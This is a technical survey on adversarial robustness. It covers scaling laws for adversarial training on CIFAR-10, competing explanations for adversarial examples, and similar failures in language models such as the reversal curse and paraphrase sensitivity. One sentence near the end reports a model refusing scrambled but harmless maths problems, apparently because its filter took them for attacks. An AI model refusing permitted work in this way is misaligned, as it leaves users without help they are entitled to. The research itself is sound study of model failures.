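B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower, and it rises if the pictures are less realistic. The formula also predicted the loss well for two generator settings that the team had left out of the fit. To convert the loss to accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their results:

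robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

They used these measurements to choose the settings for a larger network with 366 million weights. Its training run used 500 million pictures, including 300 million distinct synthetic ones. The network reached 93.68% accuracy on clean pictures and 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. The table applies the formula to this network and to larger ones.

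| Network and data | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 366 million weights, 500 million pictures, FID 1.65 | 73.6% |
| Ten times the weights and ten times the pictures | 77.8% |
| Unlimited weights and pictures, FID 1.65 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited weights and pictures, FID 0 | 89.8% |

The first prediction almost equals the measured figure, partly by luck. The formula predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack, and the real network also trained on some original photographs. The second row uses 100 times as much computation as the first and gains about four points. Using ten times as many pictures without other changes would add even less, a little over two points. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 existing models and found that robustness to milder changes also improved slowly with more data.

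The best earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they trained on. With the computing budget of the previous record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more pictures, and it scored 71.59%, almost a point higher. When the synthetic pictures are realistic, reaching a given loss takes the least computation if the number of weights and the number of pictures grow at about the same rate. When the pictures are poor, adding more helps less, and most of the extra computation should go to a larger network. A network trained only on synthetic pictures reached 71.7%, so the original photographs do not have to be in the final training set.

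Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human robustness to worst-case perturbations would take about 10^30 operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect training images. That is about 700 million times as many operations as their best network used, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

The plateau near 90% and the figure of 10^30 operations are both extrapolations. The largest training run used about 10^21 operations, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of nearly a billion. Another formula that fitted the same data has a loss floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to about 87%. The straight-line relationship between loss and accuracy comes from networks that all scored far below 90%, and it may curve at higher accuracies. Their training also used softened labels, which discourage a network from being fully certain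 and keep its loss above zero even if it is always right, so some of the floor may not reflect mistakes. The formula is specific to one training method and one family of networks, and a better method could have a different curve. It is more reliable for the next factor of 100 in compute, where it predicts small gains.

### Attacked pictures that people also mislabel

Robust accuracy might have a ceiling because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. To check, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, as did GPT-4. In one case, people took an attacked picture of a horse for a dog.

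The three people labelled about 64% of these pictures correctly on average. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, as the network did, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The claim that people also fail on about 10% of attacked pictures comes from this estimate, which is very close to the plateau in the formula.

The attack did not cause all of those failures, since the three people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered originals, which are only 32 pixels wide and include many that the network found difficult. But the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further, so their 90.46% does not measure robustness in the same sense as the network's 73.71%.

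For a stricter count, the team called a picture valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the judges gave the same wrong label. In the rest, the judges could no longer make out anything clearly.

| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
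|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Invalid pictures thus account for a little over a quarter of the network's errors under attack, leaving a gap of 17 points between the network and people. There were only three judges, and they had a stake in the result because they were on the team that built the network. A larger panel could produce different figures. Still, some changes within 8 levels do alter what a picture shows. The usual perturbation set includes these changes, but they are not perturbations if a perturbation must preserve the correct label. To get a perfect score on the benchmark, a classifier would have to give the original label to a picture that now shows something else.

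Adversarial training can alter an image so much that its label no longer clearly fits. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the ten-step attack they trained with turned a picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, while its label remained "horse". They did not measure how often this happens. If this is common, some adversarial training teaches the network wrong answers, and more pictures of the same kind would not correct that.

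### Current records

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen only slightly. The top result in Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench, 75.28%, came from applying a method called MeanSparse to a network of the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best. MeanSparse changes a network after training by suppressing small variations in its internal values, so this gain of about 1.5 percentage points did not come from more data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, perhaps because it used an older version of the leaderboard or left out methods like MeanSparse.

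Bunzel reports that MeanSparse also has the leaderboard's highest scores on two harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training pictures of each, its robust accuracy at 8 levels is 44.78%. On ImageNet it is 62.12%, but the attacker may change each value by only 4 levels, so the figure is not directly comparable with the others. The ImageNet network labels 78.80% of clean pictures correctly, 12 points below the best ordinary network.

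The leaderboard is a poor guide to how much large datasets can help on ImageNet, because 29 of its 30 ImageNet networks used no additional training data. In 2024, Zeyu Wang and colleagues reported adversarial training on about a billion captioned pictures from the web. To limit computation, they trained mostly on small pictures with weak attacks and only briefly at full size with stronger ones. When AutoAttack could change each value by up to 4 levels, their largest network labelled only about 71% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, though this was some 9 points above the leaderboard's best. The network was also very large, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the data.

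## Is missing data the reason adversarial examples persist?

Adversarial training improves slowly as networks get more images, but this doesn't show that a shortage of images makes ordinary networks so easy to fool. Researchers have offered at least six explanations for adversarial examples since 2013, and missing data is the whole cause only in the oldest. Several could be true of the same network, but they imply different effects from adding clean or perturbed data.

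### Errors too improbable to sample

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a picture a wrong label of their choice. They found one for every picture they tried, in every network. Random changes did far less harm. Even with noise so strong that people could hardly read the handwritten digits, half of the digits still got the right label. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large left a network with no correct answers.

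"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) suggested that the errors lie in pockets so improbable that training and test images almost never fall into one, but so numerous that one lies close to almost every image. Rational numbers are similar, in that a number drawn at random from the number line is almost never a fraction, yet there are fractions as close to it as you like. If this is right, the training set lacks the inputs that would correct the network.

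If the pockets were accidents of one training set, a network trained on other pictures would have them elsewhere. To test this, the researchers split MNIST's 60,000 training digits into halves, trained two small networks on one half and a third on the other, and enlarged each network's adversarial changes to a standard deviation of 0.1 of the brightness range. Changes computed for one network fooled the other network trained on the same half on 96 to 98% of test digits. They fooled networks trained on the other half on 22 to 50%, compared with under 3% for random noise of the same size. The training sample therefore matters a great deal, but networks trained on different samples also shared some errors, which more data from the same source may not remove.

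The analogy with fractions doesn't explain why training would produce a rule so strange that it fails only on fractions, a question Tanay and Griffin (2016) raise in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Adversarial examples can also exist without pockets. The toy cat-and-dog classifier from the start of this report makes errors close to almost every picture, and those errors all lie on the far side of one flat boundary.

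If pockets are the cause, training on more clean pictures or on random noise should hardly help, because both would almost always miss the pockets. Adding the examples that an attack finds should help, because each one corrects an error that random sampling would almost never reach. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks fit this pattern, with no measurable robustness after noise training and 46% after adversarial training, but a flat boundary would produce the same results.

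### Errors in ordinary noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples are about as close to the original pictures as we should expect, given how often networks err on noisy pictures. They start with a flat boundary at distance d from a picture.

Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across. That part is a single bell-curve number with standard deviation σ, however many numbers the picture has. The classifier errs when it exceeds d, so the error rate is

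μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number falls below z. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies when σ is 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A normally distributed value exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the nearest error is about 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. The noise has a length of about σ√n for a picture of n numbers, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 39 for a picture of 150,528 numbers. In the larger picture, the nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. An adversary who spreads the change evenly over all the numbers in that picture has to move each by only 0.15 of a brightness level.

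The formula also shows why reducing the error rate in noise helps so little. If the rate falls from 1% to one in a million, the distance grows from 0.23 to 0.48, and at one in a billion it is only 0.60. An adversary who may change each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 levels can move the image a distance of 1.74. A linear classifier with weights of equal magnitude would withstand this adversary only if it erred on fewer than one in 10^67 noisy copies.

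Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction, including those for noise-trained networks. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that assumes nothing about the boundary's shape. It shows that for a given error rate μ in noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this bound allows.

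One of their examples shows how rough the match can be for a single picture. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a picture of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is 0.25 away, and PGD found one at 0.19. But when any wrong class counted, PGD found an error at 0.024.

The formula connects two kinds of error without explaining why the network makes either. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is a clear exception to it. That network became robust to small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise, because its boundary is far from flat. The connection is still useful in practice for checking defences. Several published defences had only made gradients uninformative, so attacks missed errors that were still there. Ford and colleagues found that none of these defences improved accuracy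 in noise.

More clean data should help to the extent that it reduces errors on noisy pictures, and training on noisy data should help more directly. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of standard deviation 0.15 was 99.9% accurate on its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% accurate on test pictures with the same noise, so it probably needed a larger set of distinct pictures. Still, training with noise gives only moderate protection from attacks, as we would expect if even a very low error rate leaves a misclassified picture close to the original.

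### Geometry in many dimensions

Some theorists have argued that no classifier could avoid adversarial examples, whatever its training data. Justin Gilmer and colleagues began this line of work in 2018 with a study of points on concentric high-dimensional spheres. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 0.018 in size. If a classifier's errors fill a cap covering 1% of the surface, the cap's edge is therefore only about 0.042 from the equator. Half of all points lie within about that distance of the cap, although two random points are typically about 1.4 apart. For an error region of the same size but any other shape, at least as many points lie within that distance.

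Ali Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument in 2018 to classifiers that make no errors on unaltered inputs. They treat a picture as a point in a cube whose sides have length 1. Suppose that a class is nowhere more than U times as dense as pictures spread evenly through the cube, and that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to it. Then the share of the class that is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within distance ε, is at least

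1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%. A distance of 1 is about 5 brightness levels per number on CIFAR-10, and less than one level per number on an image with 150,528 numbers.

But the pictures in real classes are far from evenly spread over the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by fitting a box around its pictures. For photographs of vegetable seeds, 32 pixels wide and high, the box had an average volume of about e^(−0.80 × 3,072), or 10^−1067. U must then be at least 10^1067, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the distance of about 23 between two random points in the cube.

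The volumes are uncertain, because measuring a box in 3,072 dimensions takes more than 3,072 pictures and each seed class had only 300. The researchers added about 100 altered copies of every picture, which may vary less than new photographs would. However, the estimate would have to be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude for the theorem to apply to small perturbations.

Although the proofs don't apply, larger pictures were easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained 192 networks, covering three datasets, four designs and four ways of training or defending them. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for the most robust networks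 on food photographs, and by a factor of more than 20 on AI-generated pictures that the networks had to trace to their generators.

The squared change per pixel value fell by less than the simplest geometric argument implies, because the total length of the perturbation grew by roughly 1.3 to 2.7 times as the pictures got larger. The change per value still fell because that length was spread over many more values. If the length had stayed at 1, the squared change per value would have fallen by a factor of 39, the same factor by which the number of pixels grew.

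A shortage of data might also explain the trend, since the number of training pictures stayed the same while each picture contained more pixels. A result from one of the four designs counts against this explanation. That design uses a fixed CLIP network, which resizes every picture to 224 pixels, and trains only a small classifier on CLIP's output. The classifier's input is therefore the same size at every resolution, yet the change needed to fool the system on food photographs still fell by a factor of 6.5. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the interaction between geometry and the data or the design of neural networks.

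If a theorem like Shafahi's applied to photographs, neither clean nor perturbed data would help. Adversarial training results already rule this out for pixel changes of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy has risen to about 75%, and people still recognise most attacked pictures.

### Patterns that people do not use

The fourth explanation is that networks learn to be fragile from the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number. A feature is useful if this number correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a permitted perturbation can reverse the correlation. Training a network to tell cats from dogs accurately does not favor ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. If the network relies on the texture, an adversary can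 fool it by replacing the dog texture with the cat texture, without changing the ears.

To test whether such patterns exist, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to people.

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
2. Change the picture slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Save the altered picture with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
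4. Do this for every picture, train a new network from scratch on the result, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

With randomly chosen targets, the new network labelled 63.3% of CIFAR-10's test pictures correctly, where guessing gives 10%. In a second version, the target was always the next class in the dataset's list, so every dog was labelled a frog. A network that learned from the visible shapes of dogs would then label real dogs as frogs. The new network still scored 43.7%, so the small perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary photographs.

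Preetum Nakkiran replied later in 2019 that some adversarial examples contain no predictive but fragile patterns. He designed an attack to find changes that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these examples, the new network learned nothing that worked on ordinary test pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept the counterexample. They claim that predictive but fragile patterns are enough to make networks vulnerable, and that there may be other causes.

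In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and measured how far an adversarial change moved the copies' average answer. If the answer moves about as far as it would between real pictures of the two classes, the change has probably altered a pattern in the data. If it hardly moves, the change exploits a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

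Weak attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks produced many bugs, while stronger attacks mostly altered shared patterns. The small random crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training also affected the two kinds of example differently. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time after such a change, while examples designed not to transfer returned to the correct label 86% of the time. The measure cannot fully separate the effects of the data from those of the learner, because copies with the same design and training method may also share flaws unrelated to predictive patterns.

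Another experiment tested whether ordinary training produces a robust network once the fragile patterns are removed from the data. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and, for each training picture, altered an unrelated picture until the network's internal numbers matched those for the training picture. The altered pictures should contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. In their study, ordinary training on these pictures gave considerable robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and allowed changes of 8 levels, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They report that some fragile patterns remain in the altered pictures, which would explain part of the gap.

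If this explanation is right, more clean pictures from the same source would not help, because the fragile patterns predict the label in those pictures too. Training on attacked pictures would help, because their patterns point to the wrong class and the network has to rely on something else. Adding random noise would help only if it happened to hide the patterns.

### More features than dimensions

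In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store what they learn. Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature such as "fur" as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. It can store more features if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap does little harm if only a few features are active at once.

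An adversary can activate many features at once. Suppose 400 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. Activating each by a barely noticeable 0.025 adds 400 × 0.1 × 0.025 = 1 to "cat", as much as if a cat were fully present. Ordinary pictures almost never combine features in this way, so training doesn't prepare the network for it.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks stored more features per dimension and generally became easier to attack, except when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. Some of these networks were more robust than that number would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

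Nobody can directly count the features in a real image network like ResNet-18, which Gorton and Lewis studied, so they trained sparse autoencoders to approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which would make sense if those networks used less superposition. But adversarial training may simplify activations in other ways that make them easier to approximate. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed, so their evidence doesn't show whether reducing superposition would make ResNet-18 more robust.

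More clean data would not remove the overlaps, and a network of fixed size might store still more features if the data were more varied. Training on attacked pictures should help by penalizing overlaps, but the network would then have room for fewer features and lose some accuracy. A larger network would need fewer overlaps. Bartoldson and colleagues found that networks and datasets should grow together. This fits the overlap explanation, but Bubeck and Sellke's theorem would also lead us to expect it.

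### Class regions that fill the space

Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. For the class "cat", this region contains every possible picture that the network classifies as a cat with more than 90% probability. Most of these pictures look like noise to people. If the region extends almost everywhere in the space of possible pictures, every picture of a dog is close to it.

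The researchers sample the region by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps until the probability passes 90%. They repeat this many times and measure the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, it equals

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

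Three equal variances give 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because most of the variation is in one direction.

The other measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than r times as far away as the first with probability r^(−d), so the chance that it is more than 10% farther is 39% in ten dimensions and practically zero in 500. This method underestimates the dimension when there are too few samples, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

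| Collection | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour measure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region of an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class region of the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The maximum participation ratio for CIFAR-10 is 3,072. CLIP gave a similar result on images made up of 150,528 numbers each. Its regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a meaningless string of letters both had participation ratios above 135,000.

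If the region were a flat d-dimensional slice of a D-dimensional cube, the average squared distance from a random point to the slice would be about (D − d)/6, plus a term for the slice's limited extent. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional slice and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the regions of the more robust networks had fewer dimensions and lay farther from random points. Samples from the most robust networks were sometimes recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, but only for classes whose regions had unusually few dimensions.

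These correlations do not prove that high dimension causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training makes networks more robust, and it may shrink their class regions as a side effect. Robustness may also cause the smaller regions, because a network that keeps its cat region away from every dog image must exclude much of the space from that region. A causal test would shrink the regions without using adversarial examples and then measure robust accuracy, but none of the 18 networks was trained to reduce dimension.

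The sampling method also makes a high dimension and a short distance largely the same observation. The starting pictures are random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If the cat region is nearby, they move only a little and the samples keep nearly all of that variation. The comparison with people is uneven too, because the cat photographs in CIFAR-10 are only some of the pictures that people would recognise as cats. People would also recognise slightly noisy versions, and including those would raise the nearest-neighbour figure well above 20.

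More photographs of cats would show little about which pictures are not cats, so under this explanation, there is no reason to expect clean data alone to help much. Attacked pictures show where the boundary between classes lies in the places that matter most. Noise images labelled as belonging to no class might also help, since ordinary training sets contain none.

### What more data should do

The table compares what each explanation leads us to expect. Its third column is about ordinary pictures with random noise added.

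| Explanation | More clean pictures | More noisy pictures | More attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable pockets | Almost no gain | Almost no gain | Gain |
| Errors in noise | Slow gain | Moderate gain | Gain |
| Unavoidable geometry | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Fragile predictive patterns | No gain | Gain only if noise hides the patterns | Gain |
| Superposition | No gain at a fixed network size | Little gain | Gain, with some loss of accuracy |
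| Oversized class regions | Little gain | Some gain near the pictures | Gain |

Missing data is the cause if adversarial examples lie in improbable pockets. It is only part of the cause if they follow from errors on noisy inputs or from oversized class regions. Better examples would help in those cases, but the learner also generalises badly from the examples it has. Fragile patterns are a fault in the existing data, because the network does better in training by using them. Superposition is a fault in the learner, although it matters only because ordinary data rarely activate many features together. If geometry made adversarial examples unavoidable, changing the data or the learner would not help.

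The success of adversarial training does little to decide between these explanations, since five of the six predict it. Results from training on clean data are more informative. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and its class regions still fill most of the space, so a shortage of ordinary pictures is unlikely to be the main problem. Ordinary training lacks examples in which the visible content and the fragile patterns conflict, and collecting more photographs will almost never supply them.

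## Do large language models face the same gap?

A large language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. In tests on text, these models show some of the same failures as image networks, although the strongest models now handle changes that smaller ones fail on. This happens even though the training text repeats many facts in many wordings, which might be expected to help language models cope with a change of wording better than image networks cope with a change of pose.

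### Perturbations and symmetries in text

A typing error, a paraphrase or a new page layout usually leaves the correct answer unchanged, so each is a perturbation in the same sense as blur. Renaming a software tool that a model can call is also a perturbation. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) replaces tool names such as "search" with synonyms such as "find", after several reviewers have checked that the new name means the same thing.

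Text has no natural equivalent of a limit of 8 brightness levels, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Researchers therefore need people or other models to check that each altered text still means the same thing. A chain of paraphrases can also drift from the original meaning, much as small tilts add up to a half turn.

Other changes do form symmetry groups. Four answer options can appear in 24 orders, and a model should pick the same option in all of them, even when its letter changes. Reordering independent premises should not affect a conclusion, and renaming a variable should change only that variable's name in the answer.

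Many relations can also be reversed. If A is the composer of B, then B's composer is A, and reversing the statement twice returns the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that swapping the names is not always enough. The reverse of "Ann is Bob's mother" is "Bob is Ann's child", so a model that only swapped the names would be wrong.

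### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one direction can recall it in the other. They continued training GPT-3 on three sets of short documents about invented celebrities, so the model could not already know the facts.

1. In the first set, the name came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".
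2. In the second, the description came first.
3. In the third, each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents. These facts were there to show the model that such statements can be reversed.

Each set had 30 facts in 30 wordings. The researchers then asked about the facts in the first two sets, using questions that were not in the training documents.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
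|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to scoring, since the model had to reproduce a description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name. In the reverse direction, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set. This held for other model sizes, for the Llama-1 family and with over ten times as much data.

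Next-word training offers a simple explanation. When the name comes before the description in the training text, training adjusts the weights to make the description more likely given the name. This doesn't train the model to produce the name from the description, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the same adjustment will also make the name more likely given the description.

The failure resembles Perin and Deny's experiment with the missing upright digit, because some examples show the whole symmetry and others only part of it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) includes a closer parallel, a dataset of 20,000 artificial facts, of which 19,800 appear in both directions and 200 in only one. A model trained on it to predict the next word still scored close to 0% on the missing reversals.

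Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect using facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parents it had named, it could name the child 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The researchers suspect that text on the web seldom puts the parent first. This test is less direct than the first, because outsiders can't inspect GPT-4's training data and the model may have been trained to avoid questions about private people. But Llama-1 models, which had no such training in avoiding questions, showed the same asymmetry.

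Collecting more text closes this gap only slowly. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) say in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because word frequencies follow Zipf's law. Most facts are rare, and a rare fact may always appear in the same order.

### What the remedies change

Golovneva and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names and other chosen phrases left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation. The reversed copies are a form of data augmentation that supplies the missing direction for every fact.

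Changing what the model has to predict also helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Continuing Llama's training with a modified method raised its score by about 70 points.

To investigate why such methods work, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared two kinds of masked training, in which a model restores hidden words. One used a network that reads text in both directions. The other kept next-word prediction but placed a masked copy of the sentence before the full one.

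| Test | Reads both directions | Next-word prediction with masked copies | Either method, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, training never hides the first name, so the model never has to predict it from the rest of the sentence, and it fails every reversal. This suggests that masking works by training the model to make that prediction. The first two columns are less comparable because the two methods used different pre-trained models in the last two tests.

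If the network stored a single fact that it could use in either direction, its internal representations of "A is B" and "B is A" should be closely related. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that they were far apart. A linear classifier also could not tell the difference between a fact's representation and its reverse's apart from the difference between that fact's representation and those of some others. They conclude that the network probably stores the two directions separately, although the test could have missed a more complicated relation.

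The failure concerns facts stored in a model's weights. Berglund and colleagues found that models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. A model can therefore have learned the general rule for reversing statements and still not apply it to facts it learned in training. Putting the relevant document in the prompt avoids the problem, if someone knows which document that is.

### The same question in other words

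*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 13 models' answers change when questions are paraphrased. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded those that shared too many words with the original, then used two automatic checks to remove any that had changed the meaning. They also turned off random sampling, so that only the wording could change a model's answers.

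The table gives the accuracy of five of the models on the original questions, followed by their average accuracy over all wordings.

| Model | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% → 37.4% | 76.3% → 73.7% | 94.0% → 89.7% | 94.4% → 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% → 17.4% | 56.6% → 55.8% | 94.0% → 89.2% | 79.2% → 78.3% |
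| Qwen 3 32B | 4.2% → 4.0% | 65.2% → 61.3% | 94.2% → 88.9% | 92.5% → 87.7% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 20.4% → 21.3% | 62.7% → 58.3% | 58.9% → 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% → 1.0% | 30.9% → 28.8% | 84.9% → 80.0% | 49.2% → 52.4% |

These averages understate the changes on individual questions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by only half a point when the researchers used its most common result across wordings instead of its result on the original wording. The two results differed on 16% of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Across all models and tests, the same model gave conflicting answers to up to 47% of questions.

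Part of the loss may come from bad paraphrases. On GSM8K, all 13 models, from the smallest Qwen to GPT-4.1, lost between 3 and 6.5 points, a surprisingly uniform drop for models of such different ability. Human annotators agreed that 92 to 98% of the pairs they checked asked exactly the same thing, so changes in meaning could account for a few points. GPT-4.1's most common answer across wordings was right 93.6% of the time, almost the same as its accuracy on the originals. We would expect this if only a few wordings of each question caused errors, whether because those paraphrases were bad or because the model failed on good ones. Faghih and colleagues found that a stricter check of the paraphrases left their conclusions unchanged.

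A model often answered at least one wording of a question correctly while failing on another, so it contained the knowledge but did not use it reliably. Having the model paraphrase the question recovered part of the lost accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues had similarly improved an image network by voting over several altered copies of each picture.

A prompt's layout can matter more than its wording. Faghih and colleagues cite a finding by Sclar and colleagues that trivial changes to prompt format shifted accuracy by 76 points in the most extreme case. However, the leading models of early 2026 withstood much stranger formats.

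*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) rewrote problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways that a program can undo exactly. Some rewrites reversed every word or alternated the problem's letters with those of another problem. Others wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained the change wherever a reader would need to know it. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, which are smaller models with public weights.

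GPT-5.4 and Gemini may succeed by restoring the original text before solving the problem, which would be a form of canonicalisation. Accuracy varied with the layout. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B fell from 16% to about 1%. The researchers counted any answer that reached 32,000 tokens as wrong, so some models may have run out of tokens while restoring the text.

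Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these refusals from failures of reasoning.

### Altered versions of familiar problems

A model may do well on a well-known problem because it has memorized the answer, since popular test questions are all over the web, as were the sketches in CLIP's tests. Researchers therefore alter the problems. If they change only the names, the answer should stay the same. If they change the numbers, the answer should change, but the same method should still work. Other edits require a new method, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports that *MATH-P-Hard* makes such edits by design. A model that fails on these may be treating two different problems as the same, like a digit classifier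 that gives 6 and 9 the same label.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found signs of this gap in 11 language models. The best models were nearly perfect on familiar logic puzzles but did much worse on altered versions, often because they reproduced the memorized solution to the original. Prompts that encouraged structured reasoning helped but did not close the gap.

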